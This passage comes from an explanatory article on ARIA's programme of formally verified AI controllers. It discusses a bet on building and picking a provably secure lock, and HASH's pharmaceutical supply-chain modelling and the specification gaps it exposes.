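- If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Hatfield-Dodds wins if anyone succeeds, and his opponent wins if credible attempts fail.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each man gives half his stake to charity.
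- The people trying to pick the lock can study the design in advance, and it must allow at least a thousand different keys that are equally secure.
- The team that runs the forum LessWrong settles disputes.

They discussed the requirement for three copies. The co-author thought a single prototype would already be an important experiment. Hatfield-Dodds answered that a lock you can make only once is not practical, and that someone might bend a part in the first few hours of a picking contest.

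The bet had not reached its first deadline by early December 2026. Leaving aside the charity outcome, Hatfield-Dodds should expect to gain only if his chance of winning is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. His opponent needs only about a 9% chance, and so could have accepted the bet while thinking the lock would probably never exist.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will be better evidence of researchers' priorities than of what they can prove. Ammann's long list of possible applications does not include a mechanical lock. A finished lock would be a much better test. The proof would cover a model of springs, pins and tools, but the experts would attack the real lock, whose metal might bend, wear or vibrate in ways the model leaves out.

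### What the supply-chain team modelled

ARIA's most detailed published example of a physical application is SAILS, a HASH-led project on pharmaceutical supply chains. According to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, the team held more than 100 interviews in 2025 with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. It compiled a library of supply-chain processes and worked with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded researchers to turn them into mathematical models. It also described six possible uses, including keeping medicines cold and responding to sudden shortages.

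Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, explained the method in a post for a programme notebook hosted by Ink & Switch. The team uses Petri nets, in which a token might represent a batch of vaccine that moves from a supplier to a lorry, then to a warehouse or into quarantine. In HASH's version, each token can also carry quantities that change continuously and partly at random, such as the batch's temperature and remaining shelf life.

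Suppose a shipment is late and slowly warming. The controller can let it continue, pause it in cold storage, change its route or send replacement stock. Its objective is to minimise waste, delay and cost. The specification sets limits that the controller must respect, up to a small permitted probability of failure. For instance, the controller must not deliver a batch that has spoiled or still needs checking, or choose an action that makes overheating more likely.

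Vilkinsons argued that this approach can deal with rare combinations of events that are missing from historical records. If the world model includes both port closures and surges in demand, for example, a verifier can examine them together even if they have never coincided. He wrote that the guarantee holds "across the behaviours represented by the world model", so it does not cover forged temperature records unless the model includes them.

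HASH's report accidentally contains an example of a specification gap. For a tool that plans factory capacity, the first safety requirement is that supply must not fall far short of demand. The second reads "Significant investment is made in increasing supply which is not required." HASH obviously meant that companies should avoid such investment, and most readers will correct the mistake without noticing. A literal translation into a formal language would require the controller to waste money, and a verifier would reject any plan that avoided the waste.

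The interviews also support Dickson's view that modelling is harder than proving. Planners told HASH that they routinely adjust their software's results because its settings do not match real operations. Only the experts know the reasons for many important decisions, and some suppliers cannot or will not share data. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview from June, Vilkinsons said that a supply chain may look like a 10-step process but really have 50 steps and 20 branches. Ciaran Morinan, the chief technology officer, added that it could take colleagues a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

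The task may still be possible, because experts can describe a missing branch once someone asks the right question, and HASH is building software to help with that. Dalrymple had this kind of obstacle in mind when he said an early application should be difficult because of its many moving parts, although he also wanted applications in which people could measure what mattered.

HASH built its prototypes with synthetic data, because companies guard their records closely, and did not report testing any of its models against a company's real operating data. It acknowledged that real data is "still required" to check that a system meets a customer's needs. ARIA wrote on its programme page that the team had "identified and validated" the most promising applications, but HASH listed validating their technical feasibility and safety as work for 2026.

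Synthetic data can expose programming mistakes, but it is a poor test of whether a model matches reality if the same people's assumptions went into both. For example, if the modellers believe that customs clearance never takes more than 5 days and generate test shipments that take 1 to 5 days, the model will fit all of them, even if real shipments sometimes take 12 days.

HASH planned to run trials with multinational companies in 2026, partly to test its assumptions in real industrial settings. In May it wrote that it was already working with firms to develop and test systems. In June, Vilkinsons said that progress over the next year would mean "moving from technical foundations into real-world applications".
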